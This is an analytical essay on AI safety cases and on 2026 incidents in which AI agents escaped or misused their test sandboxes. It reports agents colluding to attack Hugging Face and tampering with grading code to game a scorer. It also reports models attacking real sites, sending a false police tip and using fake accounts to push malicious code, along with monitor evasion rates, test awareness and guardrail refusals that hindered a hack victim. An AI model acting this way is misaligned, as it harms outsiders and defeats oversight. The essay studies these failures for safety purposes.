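*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and papers that propose them for AI often cite their long use in such industries. But that record is a reason to trust an AI safety case only if the developer uses the methods behind the record.

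In those industries, work on a safety case starts before the system is built and continues until it goes out of service. Engineers list what could go wrong, decide how much risk is acceptable, and record how each design decision reduces it. AI developers more often finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing bad. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an engine is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step. Before training, an AI developer could likewise consider how to limit what a model learns about weapons, or whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to follow.

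Part of this difference will be hard to remove. An engineer can usually calculate what a thicker fan blade will do, but a developer who changes the training data has to test the finished model to find out what the change did. Other parts of the practice don't require anyone to understand how a model works internally. The external review of DeepMind's case called for a record of hazards, control over updates so that nobody uses results for one version as evidence about another, independent checks of the testing software, and people with the authority to stop a release. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a 2025 paper for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weak systems. They think such arguments matter more as systems become more capable. That is surely right if tests reveal less about a capable model.

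Ryan Greenblatt, whose point about over-optimistic planners appears on Shlegeris's list, has a different objection to safety cases. He thinks they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues see this as a version of an old complaint about "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made. They propose gathering evidence about risks throughout development, so that the argument is based on it.

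In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) also worry that a company may now have an impressive safety case that nobody there understands. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but AI can now write a coherent document, and developers are under pressure to move quickly. They propose that whoever approves a system should state what they do and don't understand about it, and show that they can explain the safety case, use it to make predictions and challenge it. They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company and on the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone, so it isn't clear that the method improves decisions.

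The imaginary company makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI to write the robots' software. To judge whether this is safe, the company would need the AI developer's safety case for the model. Barrett and colleagues note that developers don't currently provide safety cases to customers.

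## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

A developer who argues that a model can't or won't do harm is also relying on the environment the model runs in. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that AI agents under test had acted on computers or people outside the test. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running commands and using tools. Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, the modern form of the box that people argued about in 1998. The sandbox is meant to cut agents off from any software, data and internet connections that the task doesn't need.

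| Incident | What the testers assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The agents couldn't contact one another | About 1,200 were in contact, and about 700 attacked the company Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, reported in July and September | Claude had no internet connection | It did have one, and Claude models got into real systems in four incidents |
| AISI, July | The model would attack only the simulated network in its task | In 9 of 43 runs it took actions that affected real people and organisations |
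| Anthropic, reported in October | Claude would respect the limits on its use of real websites | In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping |

### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI didn't know the agents were doing this.

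Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research then investigated with OpenAI's permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. People had previously believed one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

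The agents seem to have been trying to get a better score. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited in the way the instructions require, and agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they wanted to know how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that this interest in the scorer was a more important reason for the attack than stealing answers. Agents also tended to help their peers, and over 90 per cent of the 533 that were active on the shared message board once the attack was under way quickly joined in.

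The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. An earlier article in Fortune (2026), from July, had suggested that the AI didn't know it was hacking, but its other suggestion, that the AI was just completing a task, has held up well. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although many worked hard at deceiving the scorer.

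These findings about motive are less certain than the count of agents. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have caught one.

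Contact between the agents mattered more than any one agent's skill. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If the agents are isolated, one gets out on average. If they can share what they find, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one finds a way out, which all 1,000 can then use, so the average rises to as many as 632. The agents at OpenAI did share, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. When agents can share, a planner who multiplies the risk from a single agent by the number of agents will badly underestimate the likely damage, even though this gives the correct expected number of discoveries.

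### OpenAI's response and California's lawsuit

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its findings and suggest changes, and it investigated why its safeguards had failed. OpenAI reported that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it never intended to release, so safeguards that a company adds just before release would have come too late.

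Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The earlier message boards support that argument, especially if OpenAI knew about them before July. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had already gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June, which supports it further. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its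 safeguards from the investigation, so their findings can't settle whether the company had done enough.

Fortune reported in July that Hugging Face's staff first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. The staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Refusing to handle attack material is a conservative choice when the person asking may be a hacker, but here it hindered the victim of a hack during the break-in.

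### Boxes that were already open

In Anthropic's four incidents, by contrast, Claude did not have to break out of its test environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner.

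The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* sceptically concludes that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That is right about how the models got internet access, but it doesn't fully account for what they did with it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and a model that had noticed the website was real could have stopped.

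AISI's incident suggests that noticing might not have been enough. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

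Researchers then repeated the test in simulated copies. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This mistaken belief does not fully excuse the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

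Sceptics have a better argument in Anthropic's search of its recent internal tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke through the boundary of a sandbox run with the company's own tools. The search did find sandboxes that staff had set up wrongly, and models had taken advantage of the errors, though without compromising any outside system. Setup errors therefore seem to have been a greater weakness than the sandboxes themselves.

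This is only partly reassuring. Suppose a sandbox withstands the AI 99.9 per cent of the time, but staff make a serious mistake in 2 per cent of the sandboxes they set up. The chance of failure is 1 − 0.999 × 0.98, or about 2.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from staff mistakes, which a planner who studied only the AI's abilities would miss.

AISI concluded that test environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected". This design requirement would be sensible even if Mythos 5 had been the only model to misbehave this way.

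### A false tip and a two-month delay

On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described another set of cases. Claude had run commands on a server where it shouldn't have, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required payment or permission, and bypassed limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

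In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, from the least capable of Anthropic's current model lines, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. The police were more concerned that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

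One of the four cybersecurity incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some tests that turned out to have internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A search that missed half of such incidents would have had only a 6 per cent chance of catching all four, so this one probably catches most incidents like these. It might still miss a different kind, particularly one that Claude doesn't recognise as a problem.

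Anthropic responded to the October cases by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports this step. The suspension protects outsiders without anyone having to predict what Claude will do, but it makes tests less like real use, and a model may recognise them as tests more easily. Anthropic has separately built a detector that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works, people will learn of an attempt within moments instead of months.

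METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones.

### How often Claude leaves a weak sandbox

Incidents show that a behavior is possible but are a poor guide to how often it occurs. Anthropic therefore gives its models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where a resource outside the sandbox would help finish the task. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside.

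| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39 per cent is large, while the last two models differ by only two scenarios in a thousand. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, report that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of these scenarios but go on to misbehave there much less often than earlier models did. The percentages in the table probably count only the misbehaviour, so a low figure doesn't mean that a model stayed inside.

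O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96 per cent. At best, that would reduce a rate of one in three to about one in 75. Someone planning for the worst case would probably not think of describing the rules, since a hostile AI would ignore them. Doing so works because many of the models that leave the sandbox aren't hostile. But it can't be the only precaution, because the agents at OpenAI had clear instructions and broke them.

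To measure something closer to ability, AISI researchers asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that when a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 tried to leave the weakest sandbox, it got out without raising an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions, which supports the argument that more elaborate deception is harder to hide.

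The ability to escape has therefore risen, while the inclination to misuse an escape has apparently fallen. A planner who assumes the model has bad intentions should use the 45 per cent figure. The 3.1 per cent figure is relevant only to planners who are willing to rely on the model's intentions, and there is a particular reason to be careful about doing that.

### What a suspicious model's good behaviour can show

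AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of scenarios and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in 3.1 per cent of all scenarios, it must misbehave in more than three-quarters of the 4 per cent where it suspects nothing. A second model, whose behaviour doesn't depend on suspicion, could have the same overall rate but would misbehave in only 3.1 per cent of the scenarios where it suspects nothing. The second model would be fairly safe in real use, while the first would be dangerous.

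The example borrows the 96 per cent from a different test, and a model can consider that something might be a test without believing it. The example shows only that the sandbox rate can rule out little. To narrow the range, Anthropic would have to measure how suspicion changes what the model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company has published little or nothing on this. Anthropic did find, using tools that read a model's internal activity, that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. It didn't report whether the awareness made those choices better or worse.

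The incidents could have been worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had decided they were simulated, so some models may misbehave more often when they suspect a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. That seems right, and it makes a failed test more informative than a passed one, because a model that will attack whenever it persuades itself that nobody is real can make the same mistake in real use.

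Anthropic and AISI disagree about what explains the improvement since Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have had better training, or they may be better at recognising tests. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 behave almost identically in the weakened sandbox, even though test awareness influenced Mythos 5.2's choices more often. This is weak evidence that better training explains the improvement, because the two models also differ in other ways.

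Researchers may also find it harder to tell when a model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could recognise a test without mentioning it, so if models wrote about their suspicions less often, that wouldn't prove they had become less suspicious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

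### The claim of 1998 after these incidents

None of these systems was the transhuman AI of the early debate, which was supposed to think better than any human. The agents at OpenAI spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist and recorded their plans in reasoning that investigators could read. They still got much further than OpenAI expected. Escaping a real sandbox evidently doesn't require superhuman intelligence, at least when the sandbox is as insecure as these were.

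The agents' goals were also more ordinary than people in the early debate expected. Dan Fabulich's hypothetical superintelligence would realise that it was in a box and work to be let out, but the agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test. Planners therefore can't relax when an AI shows no desire for freedom, because an impossible task and a reward for completing it may be enough to make it leave its test environment.

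No agent in these incidents talked a gatekeeper into releasing it. The closest case was when Mythos 5 pressured the software maintainer, who controlled what went into a project but could not release the model. The agents didn't need a person's permission to leave, so the incidents don't settle the question behind the AI-box role-plays of whether an AI could persuade someone to let it out.

The 2026 incidents support Yudkowsky's old point that even good software has flaws, and they also show that the people running it make mistakes. Two leading developers wrongly believed that their agents were isolated. Anyone who relies on isolation ought to check it, and to limit the harm an agent could do if the check is wrong.

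But the incidents can't show that escape is certain, because sandboxes that hold don't make the news. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the message board. In several of the tests, the developers had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and assigned hacking tasks. Four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, though that rate makes the sandboxes look more secure than they were, since many of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to get out.

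The 2026 incidents confirm Billy Brown's claim that people can't rely on keeping an AI trapped, even for AIs much less capable than the one he had in mind. They don't support the stronger claim that an AI can always escape, because some sandboxes held. A much more capable AI might have escaped those too, but nobody has tested such a system, so the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.
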